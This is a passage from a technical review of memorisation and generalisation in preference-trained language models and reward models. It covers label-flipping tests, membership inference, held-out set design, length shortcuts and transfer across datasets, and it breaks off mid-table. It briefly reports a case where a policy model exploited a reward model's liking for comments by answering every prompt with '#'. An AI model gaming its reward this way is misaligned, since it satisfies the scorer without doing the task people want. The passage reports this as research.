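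Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, using ten runs and holding each pair out twice. The results for individual pairs correlated strongly with those from the 1-billion-parameter model, and the same groups of features mattered most. The larger model memorised slightly more and was not much better on unseen pairs. This makes it less likely that the findings are peculiar to the smaller model, though the researchers do not extend them to models above 10 billion parameters.

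Holding out a whole user removes all of that user's labels from training, on average about 41 pairs in PRISM and 178 in the Community Alignment subset. The measured difference therefore includes anything the model would have learned from the user's other pairs. For example, if someone ranked response A above B and B above C, a model trained on those two pairs can predict that A beats C without training on that pair. The researchers note that memorisation varies more within users than between them, which makes it unlikely that differences between users explain the results. But this does not separate the effect of one label from the effect of the same user's other labels.

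The features are also only associated with memorisation. Short chosen responses may differ from long ones in other ways, such as answering simpler questions. Establishing a cause would require a controlled change, for instance shortening a response while keeping its content the same.

### Memorisation under IPO and RLHF

Verhoeven and colleagues studied only reward models and list DPO as an extension for future work. The closest earlier work is *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024). They studied IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, and tested whether a model would reproduce the text of its training examples.

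They split each example into a prompt and a target. They counted an example as memorised if the trained model's most likely completion nearly matched the target but that of a control model, which had not seen the data, did not. A near match meant a normalised edit distance of at most 0.1, so the edits needed to turn one text into the other amounted to no more than a tenth of its length. They left out targets that were very short or closely resembled part of the prompt. To avoid retraining for every example, they used one fixed control model for all the examples in a comparison.

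One dataset contained about 3,500 synthetic Python programs. The other contained 2,992 programs that open files, some with invented file paths designed to look like personal information.

| How the data entered training | Model | Programs memorised | File paths memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8B) | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8B) | 0.9% | 0% |
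| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

After IPO, models could reproduce about as much text from the Python programs as after ordinary fine-tuning, and roughly 20 times as much as after RLHF, which uses a reward model. The gap with RLHF arises because IPO directly raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected text. In RLHF, the language model never trains on the chosen text and is trained only on scores for text it generates.

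The size of the difference is less certain. The IPO and RLHF runs started from different models. The RLHF control had trained on other Python code, while the IPO control was the original Gemma model. Some completions may have matched because IPO training made Gemma better at this kind of code in general, and the test would count those as memorised. IPO memorised almost nothing on the file paths, so its memorisation also depends heavily on the data.

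Despite the 0.9% figure, the reward model had fitted its data. After training, it gave clearly different scores to positive and negative examples in the file-path data, while a reward model that had not seen them gave both groups similar scores. The language model did not reproduce the text, however. With a weak penalty for drifting from the reference model, it began to answer every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts a Python comment. The programs all had positive labels, and 40 to 50% of their lines were comments, so Pappu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to reward comments, a shortcut the language model could exploit without copying any training example.

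Reinforcement learning does not reliably erase what a model memorised earlier. Of 319 programs the model had memorised during ordinary fine-tuning, 43 to 47% remained memorised after reinforcement learning. The abstract's phrase "in the majority of cases" is slightly too strong for this dataset. The model also memorised some of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, but fewer than 0.5% of them even after 70 epochs.

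Later research has not filled this gap for DPO. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) focuses on supervised fine-tuning and on reinforcement learning with PPO, a common algorithm in RLHF. Papers on DPO mostly test whether one can detect that a pair was in the training set, which is different from measuring counterfactual memorisation.

### Shuffling all the labels

Training 25 models takes a lot of compute, but a single extra run is enough to measure something simpler, namely how quickly this set-up can fit labels that contain no information. Before training, one swaps the chosen and rejected responses in each pair with probability one half, then keeps these labels fixed for the whole run. No general rule can predict them, so training accuracy well above 50% means the model has memorised labels.

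Training on shuffled labels directly measures how much the set-up can memorise in practice. Suppose that after three epochs the average training margin is 2.5 with real labels and 2 with shuffled ones. Fitting arbitrary labels could then account for most of the growth in the real run. If the shuffled run reaches only 0.1, the set-up can memorise little in the time available, and the margin of 2.5 must come mostly from patterns that the pairs share.

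The shuffled-label run shows how much the set-up could memorise. The run with real labels may have memorised less, so the shuffled margin cannot simply be subtracted from the real one. With real labels, the model quickly learns general rules that fit many pairs, and the gradient weights of those pairs then shrink. With shuffled labels, most weights stay near one half for longer, so there is more pressure to memorise.

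The two runs must have the same rank, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and the accuracy should come from the finished model's predictions on the training pairs. Even without memorisation, this accuracy may be slightly above 50%, because some general feature, such as length, will match the random labels slightly by chance. The same chance match can move held-out accuracy slightly above or below 50% in a single run, but its average over several shuffles should be 50%.

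When a prompt has several responses, shuffling the label of each pair separately makes the model look less able to memorise than it is. Three responses form three pairs, and a quarter of the ways to label those pairs are circular, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. No set of scores can satisfy all three labels when they are circular. Ranking each prompt's responses at random and taking the labels from that ranking avoids the problem.

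Blair and colleagues came close to this test in a run with half of the training triplets reversed. They reported accuracy on real votes, but memorisation would have shown up in accuracy on the reversed and unreversed training triplets.

### Flipping a few labels

The second test measures memorisation by reversing a small random share of the labels, say 1,000 out of 20,000, training as usual, and counting how often the finished model agrees with the reversed labels.

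If held-out accuracy is 70%, a model that has learned only the general rule should agree with the original labels on about 70% of these 1,000 pairs, and with the reversed labels on about 30%. A model that agrees with 80% of the reversed labels has memorised many of them. This holds even if some of the original labels were wrong, because held-out accuracy also measures agreement with labels from the same raters.

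A simple model turns the result into an estimate. Suppose the model has memorised a share $q$ of its training labels and uses the general rule, with held-out accuracy $A$, for the rest. Its agreement with the reversed labels is

$$F = q + (1-q)(1-A), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{F-(1-A)}{A}$$

With $F = 0.8$ and $A = 0.7$, $q$ is 0.71. On unchanged training pairs, accuracy would be $q + (1-q)A$.

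| Share of labels memorised | Accuracy on unchanged training pairs | Agreement with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 85% | 65% |
| 75% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Agreement with reversed labels is a more sensitive measure of memorisation than ordinary training accuracy. As memorisation rises from zero to 50%, training accuracy increases by 15 points and agreement with reversed labels by 35. The general rule already gets most unchanged pairs right, so memorising them adds little to training accuracy.

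The test assumes that the reversed pairs are a random sample and that the held-out pairs come from the same mixture of prompts and raters. Near-duplicates of a reversed pair should not remain in the training set with the original label, since they would pull the model back towards it. The share of reversed labels also has to be small enough not to change the general rule much. A measured rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 reversed labels and 4.6 with 100.

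The estimate of $q$ also assumes that the model memorises reversed and unchanged labels equally often. That is doubtful late in training, when the labels it still gets wrong have the largest gradient weights. Agreement far above 30% is still evidence of memorisation, but $q$ may not match the share of the remaining data that the model has memorised.

A second run makes the comparison more direct. The first run reverses the labels of a random half of 2,000 pairs, and the second reverses the other half, so for every pair, one model trains on the original label and the other on the reversed label. In the example, models would rank the originally chosen response higher on 91% of pairs after training on the original label and on 20% after training on the reversed one. The 71-point difference estimates $q$ without held-out pairs.

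A formal privacy guarantee uses the same comparison. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who knows the prompt and both responses and wants to learn which one the rater chose. Their guarantee is that reversing one label can make any outcome at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely. In the example, the models rank the originally rejected response higher on 80% of pairs when trained on the reversed label and on about 9% when trained on the original. Training with a guarantee of $\epsilon$ below about 2.2 could not produce so large a difference on average.

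Im and Li also reversed preference labels, but to study how noise affects accuracy on new statements. Checking their models against the reversed training labels would show whether the models had resisted the noise or memorised it.

### What membership inference adds

Membership inference, which Savine used to compare LoRA ranks, also works on preference pairs. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, gave each pair the score

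$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The measure is high when training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, much like the DPO margin. Results are on the same scale as Savine's, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

On questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the test scored 0.93 for a Mistral 7B model trained with DPO and 0.52 for one trained with PPO. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO overfits more. The detection result is strong, but they tested only the finished language model, not PPO's reward model, which trained on the pairs directly. Their theoretical argument also sets $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It compares only upper limits on the two methods' errors, which does not prove that either method's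 actual error is smaller.

The score depends on the task as much as on the method. On film reviews, where the preferred response was simply the more positive one, the same DPO-trained Mistral model scored only 0.56. It had passed 90% accuracy within the first fifth of an epoch. A general rule explained nearly all the labels, so there was little to make training pairs look different from unseen ones.

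Membership inference needs only one trained model, its reference model and two comparable sets of pairs. It can also detect effects of training that barely change the counterfactual memorisation score. In the earlier example, the pair's probabilities of 0.97 and 0.93 differ by 0.04, but the corresponding margins are about 3.5 and 2.6. With enough such pairs, the higher training margins would be easy to detect, even though the model ranks the pairs correctly whether or not it was trained on them.

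For the same reason, a high score does not show harm. If every training margin rises by 1 and every held-out margin stays the same, membership becomes easier to detect and held-out accuracy does not change. Held-out accuracy could even improve while the score rises, as long as training margins rise faster than held-out ones. Feng and colleagues' DPO model on Stack Exchange was easy to attack, yet a reward model gave its responses an average reward of −1.04, compared with −1.95 for the model before preference training. A low score does not show good generalisation either, because a model that has learned nothing scores 0.5.

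In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for 100 DPO steps on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, using LoRA at rank 8. The membership test score was 0.80. When they added synthetic pairs that favoured keeping personal identifiers private, the score fell to between 0.60 and 0.63, while held-out accuracy on helpfulness, previously 61%, stayed between 60% and 62%.

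The experiment is small. Each membership test used at most 100 training pairs, and the drop did not appear consistently within each type of data. With 150 held-out helpfulness pairs per run, the standard error of accuracy is about 4 points. Yang and colleagues also measured a length-adjusted form of ranking accuracy, which depends heavily on the original model's preferences and may hardly change in 100 steps.

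The choice of unseen pairs can distort any membership test. If they come from a different period or website, the model may score them differently for reasons unrelated to training. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by using pairs that were in the training pool but that the run had never sampled. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compared 1,000 training pairs with 1,000 held-out ones and found that detection came close to guessing when the model had trained on synthetic substitutes for the real pairs, which is a useful check on the method.

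## Held-out pairs that test transfer

Held-out accuracy, like the result of a membership test, depends on which unseen pairs the developer chooses. They can come from a random split of the training dataset, from prompts or raters not used in training, or from another dataset. A three-point fall in accuracy may indicate memorisation on one of these sets and something quite different on another.

| Held-out set | Still shared with the training pairs | New |
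|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Prompts, raters, response sources | The particular comparison |
| New prompts | Raters, response sources | Prompts |
| New annotators | Response sources, often prompts | Raters |
| New response sources | Often prompts and raters | The people or models that wrote the responses |
| New dataset | At most a broad aim, such as helpfulness | Nearly everything else |
| The model's own generations | Sometimes prompts | Responses, which change as the model trains |

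A developer can learn more from two held-out sets that differ in only one respect than from either set alone. If accuracy holds on one and falls on the other, that difference is probably the reason.

### Random pairs and shared prompts

UltraFeedback, a common dataset with preferences from GPT-4, has four responses per prompt, as Chen and colleagues describe. Four responses make six pairs. If a developer uses all six and holds out a random tenth of the pairs, the training set will contain the prompt and both responses from almost every held-out pair.

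A model can exploit this without learning anything about quality. Suppose it has only memorised how many times each response won in training. The four responses are numbered from best to worst, and each of the six pairs is held out in turn while the model trains on the other five. When the held-out pair is 1 against 3, response 1 has won both of its other comparisons and response 3 has won one, so the model ranks them correctly. It also ranks 1 against 4 and 2 against 4 correctly. The other three pairs are neighbours, which have equal records when their own comparison is held out, so the model ties them. Counting a tie as half, the model scores 75% on random held-out pairs, but it would score 50% on new prompts.

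Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Let $A$ be the accuracy on pairs with no relatives in the training set, $d$ the share of held-out pairs that have a near-duplicate there with the same label, and $q$ the share of training labels the model has memorised. If memorising a pair also fixes the ranking of its near-duplicate, the measured accuracy is

$$A + d\,q\,(1-A)$$

Suppose $d$ is 20%. A short run memorises 30% of its labels and ranks 68% of truly new pairs correctly, while a longer run memorises 90% and ranks 65% correctly. Accuracy on the random split is 69.9% for the short run and 71.3% for the longer one. The longer run scores higher because it has memorised more, even though it is worse at ranking new pairs.

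Leakage of this kind usually raises held-out accuracy, so a clear fall on random pairs is good evidence that training has done harm. The absence of a fall is much weaker evidence that training has done no harm.

### New prompts and new annotators

Developers can remove this leak by putting each prompt, with all its responses, in either the training set or the held-out set. In HH-RLHF the prompt is often the history of a conversation, so different prompts can share most of their text. All the pairs from one conversation therefore belong in the same set, and so do prompts that merely reword each other.

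If accuracy rises on randomly held-out pairs but falls on new prompts during the same run, the apparent gain probably came from material the random pairs share with the training set. The new prompts should cover the same mix of subjects as the training prompts, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the training set contained little about the new subjects.

Splitting by prompt still leaves the same raters in both the training and held-out sets. In collections such as PRISM, the rater also wrote the prompt, so a model may recognise a rater's interests or writing style and apply the tastes it learned from their training pairs to their held-out pairs. Holding out whole users, as Verhoeven and colleagues did, prevents this.

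Accuracy on pairs labelled by new annotators can fall because the model has memorised individual labels or because it has learned the training raters' tastes too thoroughly. Testing it on new prompts labelled by the training raters can help distinguish these causes. If the model has learned those raters' tastes, its accuracy should rise on these pairs while it falls on the new annotators' pairs, whereas harmful memorisation should lower accuracy on both.

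New annotators could also expose a habit such as favouring confident-sounding answers, if they do not share it. But if they agree with each other less than the original group did, the highest achievable accuracy is lower and any model will score worse. Researchers can check this by comparing agreement within the two groups, or by training a second model on the new group's labels.

### Length as a shortcut

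A shortcut that predicts the labels equally well in the training and held-out sets still works when the held-out set has new prompts and raters. Length is the standard example. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a length bias in unfiltered preference data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, counted how often the chosen response was the longer one in six datasets. It was longer in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, but in 34% in RAIL, a dataset about responsible AI behaviour.

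Suppose a model ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly when the chosen response is longer and a share $b$ when it is shorter. If the chosen response is longer in a share $s$ of the test pairs, and no two responses have equal length, the model's accuracy is

$$A(s) = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

The following hypothetical models all train on data with $s = 0.59$. The first relies on length, with $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.40$. The second relies on content and is right 68% of the time, whichever response is longer. The third uses the same rule as the second but has memorised half of its training labels, which does not affect its predictions on new pairs. The last column lowers $s$ to 0.34 and keeps everything else the same.

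| Model | Training pairs | Random held-out pairs | Shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans on length | 69.5% | 69.5% | 57.0% |
| Judges content | 68.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Judges content, half the labels memorised | 84.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |

A developer who chose by random held-out accuracy would pick the model that leans on length. That model has no gap between training and held-out pairs, because its rule works equally well on both, and it loses 12.5 points when the rule becomes less useful. The third model has a gap of 16 points on the training side and loses nothing under the shift. (Memorisation can of course lower held-out accuracy as well, and then the model would do worse in both of the last two columns.)

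Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with longer and shorter chosen responses can reveal this shortcut without another dataset. It gives $a$ and $b$ directly, and the gap between 90% and 40% would be obvious. Verhoeven and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their reward models. However, this check works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought to measure, and a held-out set from elsewhere can reveal others.

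More pairs from the same source make memorisation less useful, since the model has more examples from which to learn general rules. But they don't correct a shortcut that predicts the new labels just as well as it predicted the old ones.

### New response sources and new wording

Responses from one source often share a style, and a reward model can learn to recognise the source. A developer can test for this by leaving every response from one chat model out of training. If accuracy then falls on pairs that include that chat model's responses, the reward model had relied partly on familiar styles. Paraphrasing is a more controlled test because it changes the words of a response but keeps its meaning.

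Razin and colleagues used paraphrases to find out why DPO models tend to rank unseen pairs less accurately than ordinary reward models. They call ordinary reward models explicit. They call DPO models implicit because a DPO model's score comes from its token probabilities.

In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement, then trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts, so a test that held out only prompts would have found no failure. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, ranking nearly every pair backwards.

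Im and Li's equation explains part of this result. For one-token responses, the overlap factor $a_i$ is zero when a training pair and a new pair share no tokens, so a new pair made of unseen tokens keeps its starting margin of zero however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem that an implicit model's accuracy on unseen one-token responses stays at exactly 50%, counting ties as half, if training changes only the output layer.

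For an explicit model with fixed representations, one training step on a pair changes the score of a new response by an amount proportional to

$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_w - h_l)$$

where $h_{\text{new}}$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the new, chosen and rejected responses. The tokens matter only through these representations. If "Yes" and "Certainly" have similar representations, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

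With longer responses, training an implicit model on a response can lower the score of a good paraphrase while raising the score of that response. This can happen when two different tokens are both plausible at the same point, because training on one makes the other less likely.

Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on real datasets. The results are averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three runs of each.

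| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Its own test set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same test set, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Its own test set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other maths pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

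The maths results show most clearly that a model can do well on a random test split and still fail to transfer. Both kinds of model ranked 97% of RewardMATH's test pairs correctly, but the implicit models were close to guessing on maths pairs from another benchmark. Memorising individual pairs cannot explain this, because a model that had only memorised pairs would have failed on RewardMATH's test set too. The implicit models had learned patterns that held across RewardMATH but did not apply to the other benchmark.

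In the UltraFeedback experiments, rewording lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by 4.4. The implicit models were still less accurate on the reworded pairs because they had started lower. But on maths and code they were ten points more accurate than the explicit models, which Razin and colleagues leave for future work to explain. So the claim that implicit reward models generalise worse holds for most of the tests with familiar subjects, but not for new domains.

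### New datasets

Switching to a different dataset usually changes the prompts, responses, raters and rating instructions together. Le and colleagues studied this kind of shift in weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from a dataset's labels and then labels more pairs to train a larger model. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, training on one at a time and testing on all three in the same group. The larger models had 8 billion parameters and trained for three epochs with LoRA at rank 16. Each result is an average over three runs.

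For comparison, they also trained the larger models on the datasets' own labels. The table gives the resulting accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the helpfulness datasets.

| Training data | HelpSteer3 test | Anthropic Helpful test | UltraFeedback test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The fair comparison is within a column, because some test sets are harder or noisier than others. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores almost 12 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than the model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Across all six datasets and two model families, training on another dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points.

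Training on the small model's labels widened this gap by about another point. Some gains also did not transfer. After ordinary weak-to-strong training on Anthropic Harmless, the larger Llama model beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but had no advantage over it on RAIL.

This was less common than the paper's title suggests. With ordinary training, the larger model beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 transfers to another dataset, tied in one, and was 0.04 points behind in the last. But it still ranked the new pairs much less accurately than a model trained on them.

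Two Qwen models, both trained on HelpSteer3's own labels, are a clearer example of a gain that disappeared. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.5 points higher than the 1.7-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3's test set. It lost that lead on Anthropic Helpful, where it scored 1 point lower, though this deficit is about one standard error and may be noise.

Le and colleagues also varied the LoRA rank and the length of training for Llama on HelpSteer3. Reducing the rank from 16 to 8 lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on HelpSteer3 but raised it by 1.4 on Anthropic Helpful and 1.3 on UltraFeedback. Stopping training earlier, at a point chosen using HelpSteer3 validation pairs, raised accuracy by 0.8, 2.3 and 1.5 points respectively. These differences are small for test sets of 915 to 2,332 pairs, but they suggest that extra rank or training can reduce accuracy on test pairs from other datasets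 while barely affecting it on those from the training dataset.

Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning moves the model's internal representations towards features specific to one dataset. They acknowledge that the datasets differ in too many ways for their experiments to show that this is the only cause. For the same reason, a low score on another dataset is not by itself evidence of memorisation.

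### Coverage and margins

A model can also transfer poorly because its training pairs don't cover the differences that matter elsewhere. Suppose every training pair compares a safe response with a dangerous one. Two scoring rules may agree on all these pairs but disagree about which of two computer programs is better, and the training data gives no basis for choosing between the rules.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a quantity they call connectivity:

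$$\lambda = \min_{f,g}\; \frac{\text{average of } (m_f - m_g)^2 \text{ over training pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ over test responses}}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two different scoring rules the model could learn, and $m_f$ and $m_g$ are the margins they give a pair. The variance is computed across responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. If two rules agree on the training pairs but differ on the test responses, the numerator is near zero and so is $\lambda$. High connectivity means the training pairs cover the comparisons in the test set well.

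Coverage affects accuracy together with the size of the true margins. A model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the true margin. Pukdee and colleagues turn this into a lower bound that holds with high probability for every positive $k$:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; P\big(|m^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2 \lambda}$$

where $m^*$ is the true margin of a test pair, $D$ is a constant and $C$ measures the complexity of the available scoring rules relative to the amount of data. The first term is large when most pairs have a clear winner. The second is small when coverage is good or the dataset is large.

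To test the idea on real data, Pukdee and colleagues froze Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained only a linear layer to produce scores, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all the models on UltraFeedback's test prompts and responses, with new labels from a strong reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
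| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP produced the smallest margins but the second-highest accuracy. Its connectivity was by far the highest, which fits the theory. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger margins, and the weaker results of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to their emphasis on safety.

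Four datasets are very few to base such an explanation on. UltraFeedback also has an advantage because it was tested on its own prompts and response sources. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy. The theorem is about true margins, whereas the experiment measured learned margins, which can keep growing during training even if the rankings don't change. In simulations with a known scoring rule, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

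Still, the experiment helps interpret the results of Le and colleagues. The other three datasets fell 4 to 8 points short of UltraFeedback even though the language model's representations could not change, so changes in those representations cannot be the only reason for poor transfer between datasets.

### The model's own generations

Held-out pairs, even from another dataset, test only whether a DPO model can rank existing responses. In use, the model has to write its own, and it may rank responses well without being able to write them. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs in which the chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point of a graph once. As an implicit reward model, it ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but it generated no correct cycles.

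Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO. At successive points in one epoch, the model wrote responses to 500 prompts from the training set, and GPT-4 compared them with a baseline's responses. Early on, while the weights were still close to those of the reference model, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though test loss was still falling.

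Memorisation of pairs is a poor explanation for this decline. The model saw each pair only once in that epoch. Harmful memorisation should normally have raised the loss on held-out pairs, but that loss was falling. The prompts also came from the training set, where a model that had memorised its pairs should have had an advantage.

Chen and colleagues suggest instead that pushing the margins too far damages the model's ability to write, which it acquired mostly in pre-training. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected one by 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 2 and the loss on the pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13. But both responses have become less likely, and the probability they lost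 has gone to other text that no rater has judged, some of which may be worse than either response.

They tested the role of the reference model by multiplying its term in the loss by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 2, where 1 gives ordinary DPO. Win rate and ranking accuracy moved together more closely when $\gamma$ was larger. This supports the link with the reference model, although they only speculate that the model's writing ability is damaged. The result comes from one small 2023 model.

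More recently, *Olmo 3* varied the number of preference pairs and measured performance on several kinds of task. Performance on each kind peaked at a different number of pairs and fell with more. The paper connects this with earlier theoretical work on the importance of stopping preference tuning early.

This decline does not look like memorisation either. The developers lengthened training by adding new pairs, which should make memorising individual labels less useful. Performance also peaked at different points on different tasks, which is easier to explain by a gradual change in the model's behaviour, since such a change can keep helping with one task after it has begun to harm another. Task scores alone cannot rule out some memorisation, but two runs with the same number of steps could test for it, one repeating a small set of pairs and the other using new pairs throughout. If performance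 fell equally far in both, repeated exposure to the same pairs could not be the cause.

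## Warning signs in the training run and the weights

A proper comparison of repeated pairs with new ones takes two runs, but any run longer than one epoch allows a rough comparison, because every pair is new to the model in the first epoch and a repeat after that. The training log can therefore show memorisation even without held-out labelled pairs. Researchers have also looked for signs of memorisation in the trained weights and in the routes that text takes through a model. These signals take little compute to measure, but most of them also appear in runs where nothing is wrong.

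### Loss drops at the start of each epoch

Training software normally calculates the loss on a batch just before updating the model on it. The training loss in the first epoch is therefore measured on unseen pairs, though some prompts may have appeared before if the dataset has several pairs per prompt. From the start of the second epoch, the loss is measured on pairs the model has already trained on. Suppose it averages 0.58 over the last 50 steps of the first epoch and 0.45 over the first 50 steps of the second. General improvement is too gradual to explain a sudden drop of 0.13, so most of the drop must come from the model having already trained on these pairs.

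Reshuffling the data every epoch adds a sawtooth to this pattern. On average, a pair at the start of an epoch last appeared half an epoch earlier, and a pair at the end one and a half epochs earlier. If the model partly forgets each pair in between, its loss will rise gradually during the epoch and drop at the next boundary.

Verhoeven and colleagues extended five PRISM runs to ten epochs, and the drops they had seen in their reward models continued. In the first three epochs, the average size of the gradient rose sharply with each drop. This is a little surprising, because a pair's gradient weight shrinks as its margin grows. Either the margins had become more sensitive to changes in the weights, or the gradients of different pairs cancelled each other less. The researchers conclude that the model had memorised all the samples, but an average loss cannot show that every sample was memorised.

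Howard and Whitaker (2023) tested the explanation in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* by fine-tuning a language model on multiple-choice science questions for two epochs. Both epochs used the same question order and raised and lowered the learning rate in the same way. In the second epoch, training loss fell sharply on batches the model had first seen at a high learning rate, then rose on those it had first seen at a low one. General improvement would not produce that rise. In a separate three-epoch run, validation loss got worse in the last epoch while the accuracy of the model's top three answers kept improving.

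The drops in training loss at epoch boundaries do not predict performance on new data. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes a three-epoch run with a drop at both boundaries. Training loss reached 0.29, while validation loss levelled off at about 0.47 and never rose. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) reports similar drops in training loss, followed by a rise in validation loss. Neither study used preference pairs.

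Memorisation can also begin while a model is still improving. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters and found that verbatim copying rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before validation performance peaked. A score based on short word sequences predicted the copying, and using it to decide when to stop training reduced performance only slightly. However, the score tracks copied text, so it may miss a preference model that has memorised which response won but cannot reproduce either one.

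The optimiser can produce a sawtooth too. *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon* (Liu and Ma, 2024) reports that, in small BERT language models, the pattern became stronger as the models got larger and when the Adam optimiser averaged past gradient sizes over a shorter period. Liu and Ma also reproduced it in a simple quadratic minimisation problem, and they conclude that it does not necessarily indicate overfitting. It almost vanished when they stopped reshuffling the data, and vanished when they drew each batch at random from the whole dataset. But random draws still repeat examples, so a smooth loss curve does not rule out memorisation.

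A developer can get a cleaner comparison by pausing training halfway through the first epoch and scoring 1,000 pairs that the model has trained on and 1,000 that it has not reached yet. The weights are the same for both groups, so optimiser fluctuations cannot create a gap between them. The comparison should include accuracy as well as loss.

### Chosen responses that become less likely

The DPO margin is the difference between a chosen reward, $\beta\Delta(y_w)$, and a rejected reward, $\beta\Delta(y_l)$. If the chosen reward is negative, the trained model gives the preferred response a lower probability than the reference model did. A single training step on one pair shows how this can happen while the margin grows. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Plain gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so for a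 small step

$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;\propto\; \lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$$

$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \;\propto\; g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

The margin grows in proportion to $\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. This quantity is never negative, but the chosen response still loses probability whenever the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. For example, if $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ is 4, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ is 9 and the overlap is 5, the chosen log-probability falls by 1 unit and the rejected one by 4, so the margin grows by 3. A large overlap is more likely when the two responses share much of their wording.

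This calculation holds without a repeated pair or a wrong label, so its link with memorisation is indirect. Many passes over a small dataset keep widening margins that are already positive, and each step may lower the probability of both responses a little further.

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, found the chosen reward useful for selecting checkpoints. Tang trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with rank-16 adapters to handle customer-service tasks with software tools. Each of the 161 preference pairs contrasted an action from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task. At eight pairs per step, 100 steps amount to about five passes through the data. Tang evaluated 16 combinations of $\beta$, learning rate and number of steps on 375 tasks in four domains, and gives details for three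 of the combinations.

| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result on the tasks |
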